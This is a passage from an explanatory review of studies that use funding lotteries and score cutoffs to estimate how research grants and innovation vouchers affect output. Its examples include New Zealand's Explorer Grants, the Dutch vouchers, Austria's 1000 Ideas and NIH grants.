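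The three members of a panel each give the proposal a yes or a no on two criteria. The idea must be potentially transformative, meaning it could radically change what is known and is not simply the next step in current work. It must also be viable within the term of the grant. A proposal with at least two yes votes enters the draw pool. After the draw, the council tells each applicant that their proposal was "Declined", "Fundable but not funded" or "Funded".

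Liu and colleagues also list the results of the first seven rounds.

| Year | Applications | Entered the draw pool | Won | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 116 | 17 | 3 | 14 |
| 2014 | 24 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 2015 | 45 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 2016 | 38 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 2017 | 34 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| 2018 | 60 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2019 | 77 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Total | 394 | 86 | 56 | 30 |

Chance decided the awards in only five of the seven rounds in the table, so it played a smaller part than the scheme's reputation suggests. In 2016 and 2018 the council had enough money for every proposal that passed the panels, so the 19 winners have no losers to be compared with. The other five rounds had 37 winners and 30 losers, and almost half of the losers come from 2013, when only three proposals won.

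Excluding the two years when everyone won, the chance of winning ranged from 18% in 2013 to 85% in 2017. The panels also passed 15% of applications in 2013 and 38% in 2017, so the pools may have differed in quality. An evaluator therefore has to compare winners with losers of the same round, which reduces precision. In a single round, the precision of the comparison depends on the number of winners times the number of losers, divided by the size of the pool. This quantity adds up to about 12.8 over the seven rounds, so the 86 proposals give about as precise an estimate of a grant's effect as one draw among 51 proposals in which half won.

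### What the trial found

Barnett and the health economist Philip Clarke, who had both worked on the Australian panel study, planned the follow-up with the council and the New Zealand researcher Tony Blakely. Their protocol, *What is the impact of research funding on research productivity* (2015), went online nine years before the results. Publishing the plan early makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever outcome looks best. In his fellowship application, *Meta-research* (2016), Barnett described the scheme as an opportunity for the "world's first unbiased study" of how funding affects a researcher's trajectory.

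In *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024) followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. They expressed the effect of a grant as a rate ratio, the winners' rate of an outcome divided by the losers' rate. A ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Rate ratio | 95% credible interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publications | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.39 |
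| Citations | 1.06 | 0.79 to 1.43 |

Credible intervals come from Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to the possible values of an unknown effect. Given the data and the model, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies inside the interval. If the losers published four papers a year, the best estimate for the winners would be 3.8, with an interval from 2.7 to 5.6. That range includes a loss of a third as well as a gain of almost 40%, so the trial does not show whether the grants helped.

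Barnett and colleagues concluded that there was "no clear impact of funding on research outputs", and recommended wider use of lotteries to get better estimates. In a news item from HERC, the Health Economics Research Centre at the University of Oxford, Clarke called the results inconclusive and described the trial as a proof of concept. His description is safer to repeat, because "no clear impact" is easy to misread as evidence that the grants did nothing. The trial did show that a funder can run such a study, since the council drew lots in an ordinary funding scheme and the researchers could still compare the two groups years later.

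### What limits the New Zealand result

The grants were small compared with the rest of a researcher's work. If a researcher publishes four papers a year across all projects, or about 15 over 3.8 years, and an Explorer Grant leads to one more, the rate ratio would be about 1.07. A funder might be satisfied with one good extra paper for NZ$150,000, but a 7% rise is far too small to detect in a group of 88 people.

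Some applicants also entered more than one draw, since the council lets anyone reapply regardless of earlier results. Between 2013 and 2018, 21 proposals lost in the draw. Liu and colleagues surveyed the applicants from those years and classified each person by their best result. For only 14 people was that result losing in the draw. The other losing proposals came from people who won in another year or lost more than once. Anyone who lost in 2013 and passed the panel in 2016 was certain of a grant, because everyone who passed that year got one.

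If an evaluator compares people by the result of their first draw, some of the "losers" have the same grant as the winners, which pulls the ratio towards 1.

Losing applicants could also find money elsewhere, which would narrow the gap between the groups. This should happen less often for projects proposed to Explorer Grants than to most schemes, because Explorer Grants exist for ideas that struggle to find other support. But a count of all the papers a researcher publishes includes papers from other projects, which any funder could support.

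Papers and citations are also an odd measure for this scheme. The panels look for ideas that could overturn what a field believes, and a sample of this size may contain no such success. A researcher who gives up routine work to try a risky idea might publish less for several years. So a ratio slightly below 1 would not be surprising even if the scheme worked as the council hoped. Clarke mentions that the team also tracked media coverage, which would reflect a dramatic success sooner than citations would but depends on a topic's popular appeal.

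The follow-up was also much shorter than the decade or more that Barnett had warned it might need. The money lasts for up to two years, which leaves an average of less than two years for the work to appear in journals and for others to cite it. A second look at the same researchers in the 2030s would cost little and be more informative about citations than the first, but the number of losers would still be small.

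A great advantage of trials based on publications is that publications are public, so an evaluator can count them even for people who have lost interest in the funder. Surveys depend on applicants replying. When the council surveyed people who had applied from 2013 to 2018, 61% of the lottery winners replied, compared with 36% of the lottery losers and 24% of those whom the panels had declined. Of the 23 winners who replied, 78% found it acceptable to award Explorer Grants at random, compared with 44% of the 48 declined applicants. The people who were easiest to reach were therefore also the most satisfied. The voucher trials have the same weakness because they rely heavily on surveys.

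### Dutch vouchers for buying research

In September 2004 the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs offered small and medium-sized firms 100 "innovation vouchers", each worth up to €7,500 of work by a university or another public research institute. The ministry wanted to introduce firms to researchers they seldom hired. It planned to hand out the vouchers first-come, first-served, and to draw lots if more firms applied on one day than there were vouchers left. On the first day 1,044 firms applied, so a notary drew lots.

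Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg (2006), in *Do innovation vouchers help SMEs to cross the bridge towards science?*, used the draw to measure how many extra research projects the vouchers caused. They worked at CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau. Unlike the New Zealand council, the ministry did not review proposals for quality or even require firms to submit them. Every eligible firm that applied on the first day was in the draw, so comparing winners with losers gives the average effect across all of them. Cornet and colleagues warn against applying this estimate to a larger scheme, because firms that rush to apply to a pilot may already have a research question in mind.

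Winners had until 31 December 2004 to agree on a question and commission an institute to answer it. The institute then claimed the money from the government, and the firm paid only if the work cost more than the voucher covered. In spring 2005 the agency that ran the scheme telephoned all 100 winners and a random 500 of the 944 losers. It could not reach 249 of the 600 firms, and another 37 refused. After dropping one faulty record, Cornet and colleagues had data on 71 winners and 242 losers.

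The table shows how many of these firms commissioned a research project in each period. The last row covers projects that firms had just commissioned or were still planning.

| Period | Winners (of 71) | Losers (of 242) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2004 | 4 | 19 |
| January to September 2004 | 3 | 9 |
| October to December 2004, when vouchers were valid | 62 | 20 |
| January to April 2005 | 3 | 19 |
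| From May 2005 | 4 | 11 |

In the voucher period, 87% of winners and 8% of losers commissioned a project, a difference of 79 percentage points (95% confidence interval 71 to 87). So of every ten vouchers, about eight paid for a project that would not otherwise have happened at that time, one paid for a project the firm would have commissioned anyway, and one went unused. Since unused vouchers cost the government nothing, it paid at most about €8,300 for each extra project.

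Much of this effect follows from the design of the voucher. Firms could spend it only on research, and about three-quarters of the projects cost the firm nothing. The losers' 8% is more informative, because it shows how few of these firms would have paid for the work themselves. Among surveyed firms that had never commissioned research, 42% gave its price as the reason.

Missing survey data cannot explain a result this large. Even if none of the 29 winners missing from the data had used their vouchers, 62% of all winners would have commissioned a project, 54 percentage points more than the surveyed losers.

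Cornet and colleagues also checked whether the vouchers had simply brought forward projects that firms would have paid for later. If so, winners should have commissioned fewer projects than losers once the voucher period ended. The last two rows of the table show a tiny shortfall, with 7 projects for 71 winners (10%) and 30 for 242 losers (12%). Some of the losers' projects may also have used vouchers from a second round, which was open to them but not to the winners. Few firms commissioned anything outside the voucher period, and many had trouble remembering dates, so Cornet and colleagues did not try to estimate the size of the shift.

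The survey also asked firms what they would have done if the draw had gone the other way. Evaluators often have to rely on such questions when there is no lottery, and here they could check the answers against the draw. Among the winners who had used their vouchers, 76% said they would have commissioned fewer projects without one, and 86% of losers said they would have commissioned more with one. Both figures are close to the effect of 79 percentage points estimated from the draw. But the firms were answering a simple question about a recent purchase, and a scientist would find it much harder to say how many papers a grant had added over five years.

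The 79-point estimate may instead be too low. The application form asked firms what question they would like answered, which may have prompted some firms that lost the draw to hire an institute. If so, the true effect of the scheme is larger than 79 points. The survey cannot show how often this happened, because every firm in it had applied.

### Whether the Dutch effect lasted

The ministry held the second round in March 2005, when 1,700 firms applied on the first day for 400 vouchers. Cornet, van der Steeg and Vroomen (2007), in *The effectiveness of the innovation voucher 2004 and 2005*, interviewed applicants from both years by telephone. They again found that the vouchers had led more firms to commission research, but winners worked with public institutes no more often than losers over the next year and a half. They found some evidence that winners had improved their production processes,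 but none that they had launched or improved products. Half of the 2004 winners did not take part in the interviews, which matters more here than in the first study because effects this subtle could easily depend on who answered.

Statistics Netherlands later made it possible to follow the firms without asking them anything. Roelandt and van der Wiel (2020), in *The long-term impact of Dutch innovation vouchers*, report on research that linked the applicants to official business records from 2004 to 2016. Twelve years after the draw, winners compared with losers had:

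- a survival rate 4% higher;
- 5% more use of a tax credit for research staff;
- 12% more hours of research and development;
- 12% more employment.

These differences appeared within two years of the lottery and stayed about the same size. Winners were also somewhat more productive, but not by a statistically significant margin.

Using records avoids the problem of missing answers, and this is the longest follow-up of any of these draws. But a 12% rise in employment is a lot to expect from a single payment of €7,500. For a firm with 19.5 employees, the average among the 2004 applicants, it would mean more than two extra jobs. A gap of that size can also exist before anyone spends a voucher. In the 2005 telephone survey, winners had an average of 19 employees and losers 16, a difference of almost a fifth, which Cornet and colleagues attributed mostly to a larger share of tiny firms among the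 losers. The register study covered a different and larger set of firms, so its result may still be right, but it depends on how well the analysis allowed for the firms' size at the start. Roelandt and van der Wiel, who both worked for the economics ministry that had launched the scheme, give no margins of error for the four differences.

Their explanation is that the voucher gave most firms their first contact with suppliers of new knowledge, which changed how they thought about research. The 2005 survey only partly supports this. Of the 313 firms, 270 had already had some contact with a research institute, but at most 35 reported commissioning anything from one before the voucher period. The first purchase, perhaps more than the first contact, may have changed their habits.

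Roelandt and van der Wiel add that the productivity gain is statistically significant among winners who went on to do research regularly. That finding deserves less weight than the comparison of all winners with all losers, because firms chose after the draw whether to continue. The better-run ones probably continued more often, so this comparison is open to selection bias.

The 2007 and 2020 findings may both be right, although they seem to contradict each other. The 2007 interviews showed that firms did not keep hiring public institutes, while the register study measured research that firms did themselves. A firm could learn from one university project that research is worthwhile and then hire its own engineer. Alternatively, winners may have become better at claiming the tax credit. If the research hours in the records came from firms' claims, some of the 12% rise could reflect better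 claiming rather than more research. That would not explain the extra employment.

### Creative Credits in Britain

The British charity Nesta ran a similar lottery to see whether firms would innovate more if they worked with designers, advertisers or other creative businesses. *Creative Credits* (Bakhshi, Edwards and colleagues, 2013) presents it as a controlled experiment in industrial policy. Each credit was worth £4,000. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's record of the trial, firms had to add at least £1,000 of their own. Cornet and colleagues had recommended such a contribution for the Dutch vouchers, reasoning that a firm will put in its own money only if it expects some benefit.

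The researchers repeatedly surveyed firms that had received credits and firms that had not. In the six months after the projects ended, recipients innovated more and their sales grew faster. After 12 months, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Bakhshi and colleagues concluded that the benefits had not lasted. They argue that the government's usual evaluation methods would not have revealed this, and that the government should use randomised trials more widely.

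What Works Growth, which reviews evidence on local economic policy in Britain, interpreted the results the same way. It found that the credits increased innovation in the short term, but that this translated only weakly into sales and the credits had no long-term impact.

According to the trial record, the early difference in sales growth was only weakly significant, and the gap between the average growth rates was even bigger at 12 months. The gap stopped being significant because the estimate had become less certain, which can happen when fewer firms reply or when their growth rates vary more. The loss of significance does not show that the effect on sales had disappeared, because the trial was too imprecise to tell whether it had grown, shrunk or never existed.

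The evidence on habits is more consistent. The credits had no significant effect on whether firms intended to innovate in future, cooperated with others on innovation, or planned to work with creative businesses again. In the Dutch interviews of 2007, the extra contact with universities also ended with the voucher. Only the long-run Dutch records suggest that a small payment can change a firm permanently, and nobody has run a comparable check on the British firms' official records.

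### Other draws

Several more funders have held lotteries without any published comparison of what winners and losers later achieved. *Using lotteries to increase fairness and efficiency in research assessment* (Barnett, 2025) lists Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and Britain's Natural Environment Research Council among them, along with the schemes in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Innovate UK, the British government's innovation agency, has also awarded vouchers for expert advice by lottery, according to Nesta.

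Recent research on grant lotteries has mostly examined the selection process. The German study *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, for example, looks at a scheme that draws lots first and reviews only the winning proposals. It measures who applies, what the process costs and how satisfied people are with it, but does not follow the careers of applicants who lost the draw.

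The next substantial result will probably come from the British Academy, which is working with Clarke and his colleagues to study the effect of its small grants. The academy's 2025–26 round alone produced more than four times as many awards as the New Zealand council made in seven rounds, and it also had far more unsuccessful applicants. But each grant is worth at most about a seventh of an Explorer Grant, so it will probably change a researcher's output less.

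Sweden and the Netherlands have both allocated places on medical degrees by lot. Barnett uses these lotteries as an example of how random allocation can reveal effects that take a lifetime to appear. He quotes a finding that having a doctor in the family leads people to invest more in preventive health and to live longer. Researchers could detect this benefit to relatives, who had never entered a draw, only by tracing whole families. Nobody has yet looked for similar spillovers from a grant lottery, for example among the students and co-workers of the scientists who won.

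## What evaluations of other lottery schemes have measured

Most evaluations of grant lotteries examine who applies, who wins and whether researchers accept the draw. Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel (2023), in *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?* ("Should lotteries partly replace funding decisions?"), complained that the literature on funding lotteries was mostly theoretical and contained hardly any studies of their effects. The evaluations in the table have added a good deal of evidence since then, but none compares the later work of researchers who won a draw with that of researchers who lost.

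| Scheme | What the evaluators compared | What they report about losers of the draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austrian Science Fund, 1000 Ideas | Funded applicants with all rejected ones, and with winners of conventional grants | Publications, combined with those of everyone the reviewers turned down |
| Volkswagen Foundation, Experiment! | Projects that a jury chose with projects drawn by lot | Nothing |
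| British Academy, Small Research Grants | Applicants before and after the switch to a lottery | Nothing on later work |
| Freiraum, a German scheme for university teaching | Women's applications and grants before and after the switch, and the cost of the process | Nothing on later work |

### Austria's 1000 Ideas programme

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) offers €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years of daring, early-stage research. Two members of its scientific board score each anonymous application, and an international jury discusses the most promising ones. The jury recommends some for immediate funding and judges others worthy of funding. The board then draws sealed letters to choose winners from the second group, about as many as the jury recommended for immediate funding. Over five calls from 2020 to 2025, 107 of 1,135 applications won grants.

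Vingre, Machado and colleagues evaluated the scheme for the fund in *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (2026). Their main estimate is a difference-in-differences, which is the change in funded applicants' publications after the decision minus the change among unfunded applicants over the same years. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but it assumes that publications in both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had received a grant.

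Funded applicants began to draw on a wider mix of disciplines. Their score on an index of interdisciplinarity rose by 0.027 more than that of unfunded applicants, about a sixth of the index's standard deviation, and the 95% confidence interval only just excludes zero. Vingre and colleagues found no clear effect on citations, but the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a fall of 0.2 to a rise of 1.2 in a measure that averages about 1.6 and equals 1 for a typical paper in its field. Policy documents also cited funded applicants more often, but Vingre and colleagues give that result little weight because such citations are rare and the effect was weaker when they used other comparison groups.

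None of these estimates relies on the random draw. The funded group includes both lottery winners and applicants the jury chose, and reviewers rejected most of the unfunded group. Funded and unfunded applicants followed similar trends in interdisciplinarity before the decision, which is reassuring. But reviewers judged the applicants' plans and may have favoured people who were about to move into a new field anyway, a possibility that past publications can't rule out.

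Vingre and colleagues also found that citations varied more among 1000 Ideas grantees than among winners of the fund's conventional grants, as one would hope from a scheme that takes risks. They measured this variation as the standard deviation of citation scores after subtracting each group's average path.

| | Conventional grants | 1000 Ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funded applicants | 2.45 | 3.01 |
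| Unfunded applicants | 2.52 | 2.97 |

The scheme seems mostly to attract researchers whose citations vary more to begin with. The gap in spread between the programmes is 0.56 among funded applicants and 0.45 among unfunded ones, so about four-fifths of it exists without the funding. The evaluation instead attributed the extra spread to the conditions of the funding, because the gap was statistically significant only among funded applicants.

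One analysis uses the draw, but only to study who gets selected. Outside the lottery, applicants with a more interdisciplinary record were slightly less likely to win. Among proposals in the lottery, an interdisciplinary record one standard deviation above average was associated with a 10.5-point higher chance of winning, and a citation record one standard deviation above average with a 15.8-point lower chance. In *Funding high-risk research*, a summary for other funders, Vingre takes this as a sign that the lottery changes what gets funded.

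The lottery removes any preference the jury has for conventional records, but a fair draw cannot favour interdisciplinary applicants or penalise highly cited ones. The differences between the lottery's winners and losers must therefore be due to luck, or to combining calls with different odds, and would probably not recur in new draws. A follow-up evaluation would still have to adjust for the winners having started with weaker citation records than the losers.

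Such a follow-up looks feasible. Vingre and colleagues reasonably considered the draw pool too small for precise estimates, but it is probably larger than New Zealand's. If all five calls resembled the first, in which 31 proposals competed for 12 grants, the Austrian draws would contain almost three times as much information as the New Zealand ones. Publications from the later calls will take a few more years to appear. Some losers will also have won a grant in a later call, because applicants who lose the draw, unlike other rejected applicants, may resubmit the next year. In its response to the evaluation, FWF said that, if its 2027–2029 budget allows, it would keep 1000 Ideas as a separate programme with the option of a draw, so the pool may keep growing.

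### What the Austrian grantees reported

Vingre writes that around a quarter of awardees reported that their projects had failed to achieve their original aims, but the full report gives 21% (12 of 56 survey respondents). Another 25 said the question did not apply because their projects were still running. Excluding them raises the share to 39% (12 of 31). The survey defined failure broadly, for instance as a major hypothesis that the data did not support, and many respondents said they had learned something useful from the failure. Nobody asked holders of conventional grants the same question, so it is unclear whether 39% is high.

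Of 61 awardees who responded, 56% said that their project would not have happened without the grant, and another 30% were unsure. The rejected applicants offer a rough check on this. When asked what they had done or would do after being rejected, 37% said they would drop the idea, a third would resubmit it to the same scheme, and the rest would look for money elsewhere. Winners may therefore overestimate how much depended on their grant. A better check would cover only people who had lost the draw, as in the Dutch voucher survey, and record what they did rather than what they intended.

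Estimates of follow-on funding vary even more. The programme has cost €16.3 million, and grantees reported €47.5 million of later funding in ResearchFish, an online system for recording research results. Vingre and colleagues calculate from this that each euro attracted about three more. In the survey, however, 12 awardees reported a total of €6.2 million, or about 40 cents per euro. Vingre and colleagues attribute the difference partly to ResearchFish entries that include large joint grants only loosely linked to the original project. Both figures also count money that grantees would have won without 1000 Ideas. Subtracting the later funding of lottery losers would correct for this, and the fund could find much of that funding in its own records.

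### Experiment! compared two groups that both had grants

The Volkswagen Foundation's Experiment! scheme funded 183 projects in the sciences and engineering between 2013 and 2021, from more than 5,000 applications. Grants were worth up to €120,000, according to Knoke's article for the foundation, *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*. In each round, staff shortlisted 80 to 120 anonymous proposals for the jury. From 2017, the foundation also drew lots among eligible proposals to pick as many winners as the jury had chosen.

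The foundation asked two outside researchers, Martina Röbbecke and Dagmar Simon, to study the change. Women submitted one in six of the successful proposals before 2017 and one in four afterwards, in line with their share of applicants. Early-career researchers also did better, and more of them are women. The lottery may not explain the whole increase, because women's share of applicants rose in the last rounds.

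Some jury members worried that a lottery would lower the quality of the research, so the foundation compared the projects chosen by the jury with those drawn by lottery. In both groups, 60% had produced publications. Patents and effects on careers were also very similar, according to *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, a report by DORA, an initiative to improve research assessment, on a talk by the programme's director.

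Every researcher in this comparison had received a grant, so it tests how the foundation selected projects. In the notation used earlier, it compares the average Y(1) of projects chosen by the jury with that of projects chosen by lottery, and it does not involve Y(0). The two groups could have published equally often whether the grants had made no difference or no project could have gone ahead without one.

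The result is weak even as a test of selection. If all 183 projects had been split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the projects the jury chose could still be somewhat more likely to publish. Publishing anything is also a low bar for a scheme that hoped for a few exceptional results. To measure the effect of the funding, the foundation would have to follow the applicants whom the jury considered eligible but who lost the draw. Neither Knoke nor DORA reports anything about them.

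### A trial that separates the jury from the money

Mutz and colleagues propose that evaluators study Experiment! with a "doubly randomized preference trial". In medicine, this design helps researchers study treatments that patients have strong views about. Chance first decides which patients may choose their treatment, and a second draw then assigns a treatment to everyone else. In a grant competition, the jury does the choosing:

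1. Staff or reviewers remove the proposals that are too weak to fund.
2. A first draw divides the remaining proposals into two halves.
3. A jury chooses the winners in one half.
4. A second draw chooses the same number of winners in the other half.

Suppose 200 eligible people apply, and each half receives 20 grants. Some years later, the evaluator counts everyone's papers.

| Group | People | Average number of papers |
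| --- | --- | --- |
| Jury half, funded | 20 | 9.5 |
| Jury half, rejected | 80 | 6.5 |
| Lottery half, won | 20 | 8.2 |
| Lottery half, lost | 80 | 7.0 |

The lottery half shows that a grant adds 8.2 − 7.0 = 1.2 papers for the average eligible applicant. It also shows that eligible people without grants average 7.0 papers. Because chance made the two halves alike, the 100 people in the jury half would also have averaged 7.0 papers if none of them had won. The 80 whom the jury rejected averaged 6.5, so its 20 winners would have averaged

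(100 × 7.0 − 80 × 6.5) / 20 = 9.0 papers

without their grants. They published 9.5, so the money added only half a paper each. A comparison of the funded projects alone, like the one at the Volkswagen Foundation, would have favoured the jury by 9.5 to 8.2, although its grants added less than half as much.

A scheme that funds all of the jury's favourites cannot produce this estimate by itself, because it leaves no comparable people without a grant. In the preference trial, the lottery half includes people whom the jury would have chosen, and most of them lose. But the calculation magnifies errors. If the true average without grants were 7.2 papers instead of 7.0, the jury's winners would have published 10 papers without their grants, and the money would appear to have reduced their output by half a paper. A trial of this size could therefore provide some evidence about the average eligible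 applicant but very little about the jury's favourites.

Mutz and colleagues also discuss how a lottery might affect people's motivation. According to attribution theory, which concerns how people explain their successes and failures, someone who wins by luck gains no confidence from it, and someone who loses repeatedly may come to feel helpless. Part of a grant's effect may come from recognition, so if winners know they were chosen by lot, their grants could have less effect than the same money awarded by a jury. The Austrian and Volkswagen schemes avoid this problem for winners by not telling them whether a jury or a draw chose them.

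### How the British Academy's lottery changed who applied

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared applications for the academy's small grants before and after the lottery began in 2022 with applications for its postdoctoral and mid-career fellowships. This is another difference-in-differences study, and it uses the fellowships to estimate what would have happened to the small grants without a lottery.

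About 500 more people applied each year, a large rise for a scheme that received more than 1,200 applications in 2025–26. The number of applicants grew in every demographic group that Thomas and colleagues analysed, and both inside and outside the Russell Group, an association of large research universities. Asian and British Asian applicants increased disproportionately, and the share of white applicants fell.

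The fellowships are an imperfect comparison because they serve people at particular career stages. Anything else that made small grants more attractive after 2022 would also look like an effect of the lottery. Still, these data are better evidence about behaviour than the Austrian survey, in which most applicants said the draw had not influenced their decision to apply. Only 48% of the unfunded Austrian applicants knew about the draw when they applied. The Austrian scheme has also used a lottery since its first call, so there are no earlier applicants to compare with.

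The larger pool of applicants gives the academy more losers to follow, which makes its estimate of the grants' effect a little more precise. But the estimate will describe people who apply to a lottery, some of whom would not have entered the old competition. If small grants help these new applicants more than they helped earlier ones, for instance because the new applicants have less access to other money, the estimate will overstate what the scheme achieved before 2022.

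### Lotteries held before peer review

Some funders now hold the draw before reviewers assess full proposals. The Research on Research Institute's *'Lottery First' methods*, the programme for a meeting of funders in December 2026, describes two of these schemes. Freiraum, from Germany's Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, is open to about 280,000 people who work in university teaching. It accepted applications first-come, first-served in 2022 and introduced a lottery in 2023. Applicants send a short expression of interest, a draw decides who may submit a full proposal, and reviewers then choose among those proposals. Denmark's Villum Foundation has done the same in the last two rounds of Villum Experiment, its scheme for unorthodox ideas, because rising demand had lowered success rates.

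The evaluation of the German scheme, *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, reports that submissions from women rose by 10% and funded projects led by women by 23% compared with the earlier procedure. It also estimates that the process cost 68% less than conventional single-stage peer review, mainly because fewer people write and review full proposals. About half of applicants preferred having the lottery before peer review.

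A lottery before review creates a far larger group of losers, and researchers could in principle use it to measure the effect of grants. But it randomises only the chance to apply, and reviewers still decide who gets the money. Suppose 2,000 people express interest, the draw invites 400, and reviewers fund 100 of those. Comparing the 100 grantees with the 1,600 losers would bring back selection bias, because the reviewers chose the 100. The fair comparison is between all 400 invited people and the 1,600 who lost the draw.

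If a grant adds two papers, the invited group will publish only half a paper more on average, because three-quarters of its members got nothing. Dividing the gap by the share who won a grant recovers the effect:

0.5 / 0.25 = 2 papers

Evaluators use the same correction when officials fund proposals out of order. It quadruples the uncertainty. On the measure of precision used earlier for the New Zealand draws, the 400 and 1,600 people provide 400 × 1,600 / 2,000 = 320 units, and multiplying by 0.25² to allow for the dilution leaves 20. If the funder had instead reviewed proposals first and drawn 100 winners from 200 fundable ones, the comparison would have been more precise with a tenth as many people, providing 100 × 100 / 200 = 50 units.

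The early lottery does better when reviewers fund most of the people invited. If the funder invited 200 people and funded half of them, the figure would be 45, almost as high as for the later draw.

The two kinds of lottery also measure the effect of grants on different applicants. A draw among proposals that reviewers cannot separate measures it for borderline cases, while a draw before review measures it for applicants whom reviewers would fund if they saw their proposals. An ordinary competition funds the latter applicants, so it provides no comparison group for them.

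The correction also assumes that an invitation affects someone's output only by leading to a grant. That may be wrong, because writing a full proposal takes weeks that people who weren't drawn can spend on other work. It may also sharpen an idea that the applicant then pursues without the money. An evaluator could test for this by checking whether invited people who didn't get a grant published unusually little in the months after the deadline, though reviewers' choices would complicate that comparison too. Any such study would need the funder to keep the names of everyone who submitted a short form, including the great majority who never wrote a proposal.

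## Studies of publications among applicants with similar scores

Most estimates of how a grant affects a researcher's publications come from ordinary competitions, because some funders keep the scores of both winners and rejected applicants. Some economists use regression discontinuity, which measures the jump in output at the funding line. Others compare winners and losers across the whole range of scores, adjusting for those scores, earlier publications and anything else in the funder's records. This second method, like any matching on records, can leave some selection bias.

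| Funder and scheme | Applications from | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US National Institutes of Health, research grants and postdoctoral fellowships | 1980–2000 | Cutoff, and a regression that adjusts for scores and earlier output |
| Marsden Fund (New Zealand) | 2003–2008 | Cutoff, and a regression that adjusts for panel rank and earlier output |
| European Research Council | 2007–2013 | Cutoff, and a comparison of changes over time |
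| FONDECYT (Chile) | 1988–1997 | Cutoff |
| Swiss National Science Foundation, project grants | 2005–2019 | Regression and matching, no cutoff |
| UK Medical Research Council, early-career awards | 2006–2016 | Weighting by estimated chance of success, no cutoff |

### The effect of NIH grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, follows reviewers' scores closely enough when awarding grants to allow a cutoff study. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2007) analysed applications for the NIH's standard research grant, the R01, and its postdoctoral fellowship, the F32. Their data included 54,742 R01 applications from 18,135 researchers, and the average grant was worth $1.7 million.

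NIH institutes fund the proposals with the best scores until the money runs out, so the cutoff is not fixed in advance and differs by institute and year. Jacob and Lefgren worked out where each cutoff would have fallen if officials had funded strictly in order of score, and then measured each proposal's distance from its cutoff. Because there were many cutoffs, some other event is unlikely to have coincided with all of them. Panel members would also have found it hard to give a favoured proposal a score just good enough for funding, because nobody knew where the cutoff would fall until all the scores were in.

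Officials did not always follow the order. They funded 8% of R01 proposals on the losing side of the line and passed over 4% on the winning side. Rejected applicants could also revise and resubmit their proposals, and 24% of applicants on the losing side eventually got their grant, compared with 96% on the winning side. Jacob and Lefgren therefore used the correction for a fuzzy cutoff. They also dropped 5,089 applications from institutes and years in which more than a tenth of the decisions broke the order.

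Resubmission provided a second source of evidence. Nearly all applicants on the winning side of the funding line got a grant whatever their exact score, while on the losing side the chance of eventually getting one fell steadily as scores got worse. If grants add papers, output should fall faster with worsening scores on the losing side than on the winning side. The R01 estimate combines this difference in slope with the jump at the funding line.

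| Outcome over five years | R01 research grant | F32 fellowship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers by unsuccessful applicants | 14.5 | 4.6 |
| Extra papers, cutoff estimate | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Extra papers, regression with controls | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| Citations of unsuccessful applicants | 485 | 200 |
| Extra citations, cutoff estimate | 38 | 23 |

The R01 gain of 0.85 papers has a 95% confidence interval from −1.07 to 2.77, or from a 7% fall in output to a 19% rise. The regression estimate of 1.18 papers is more precise, but Jacob and Lefgren treat it as an upper bound because reviewers may have noticed strengths that the data do not record. The regression estimate roughly doubles over ten years, so the small gain is not simply due to a short follow-up period.

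The cutoff estimate did badly on one check. Applicants who got an R01 because they scored just inside the cutoff had published 5.5 fewer papers in the ten years before they applied than similar applicants who missed it, so the two groups probably differed from the start. The main estimate adjusts for earlier output, which should remove part of the problem, but the estimate may still be too low. Jacob and Lefgren reply that the regression probably errs in the other direction, so the true effect lies between the two estimates, and both are small. That is a reasonable argument about the most likely effect, but it doesn't account for sampling error. The cutoff data are also consistent with a gain of two papers, or 14%.

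The fellowship increased publications by a larger percentage than the R01 did. The statistically significant gain of 0.86 papers is almost 20% of what unsuccessful applicants published. Fellows were also 11% more likely to publish anything and 23% more likely to publish at least five papers. In years six to ten, the cutoff estimate was 1.2 extra papers on a base of 5.8, but was significant only at the 10% level. A fellowship lasts up to three years and paid $35,000 to $50,000 a year in 2003, plus a payment to the host institution. It therefore added about as many papers as an R01 for perhaps a tenth of the money.

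### Whether losers find other money

Jacob and Lefgren suggest that R01 grants add so little because unsuccessful applicants pay for the same work in other ways. If many funders look for the same good projects, a project the NIH turns down will often find support elsewhere. A postdoctoral fellowship is harder to replace because it is often the recipient's main or only income. If so, a single R01 can add almost nothing to the winner's output even if research funding as a whole is very productive.

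They tested this in two ways. First, they checked grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), another large US funder. Winning an R01 reduced a researcher's NSF funding by about $22,000 over five years, which is small next to $1.7 million, though the NSF is only one of many possible sources. Second, they sampled about 500 applicants, took two papers from each published three to five years after the application, and read the acknowledgements. Of the papers they could find, 83% listed at least one source of funding, and the average was 2.45. Papers by unsuccessful applicants listed the NIH less often, but they were just as likely to have some funding, and the number of sources did not differ significantly.

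This evidence is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it. Projects abandoned for lack of money produce no papers to sample, so published papers will tend to have funding whether or not rejected applicants usually found it. Jacob and Lefgren point out that more than 80% of R01 applicants had at least two papers in the period. This addresses the concern that many rejected applicants had stopped publishing, but the missing projects could belong to people who were still publishing other work. The number of funders named on a paper also doesn't measure how much each one paid.

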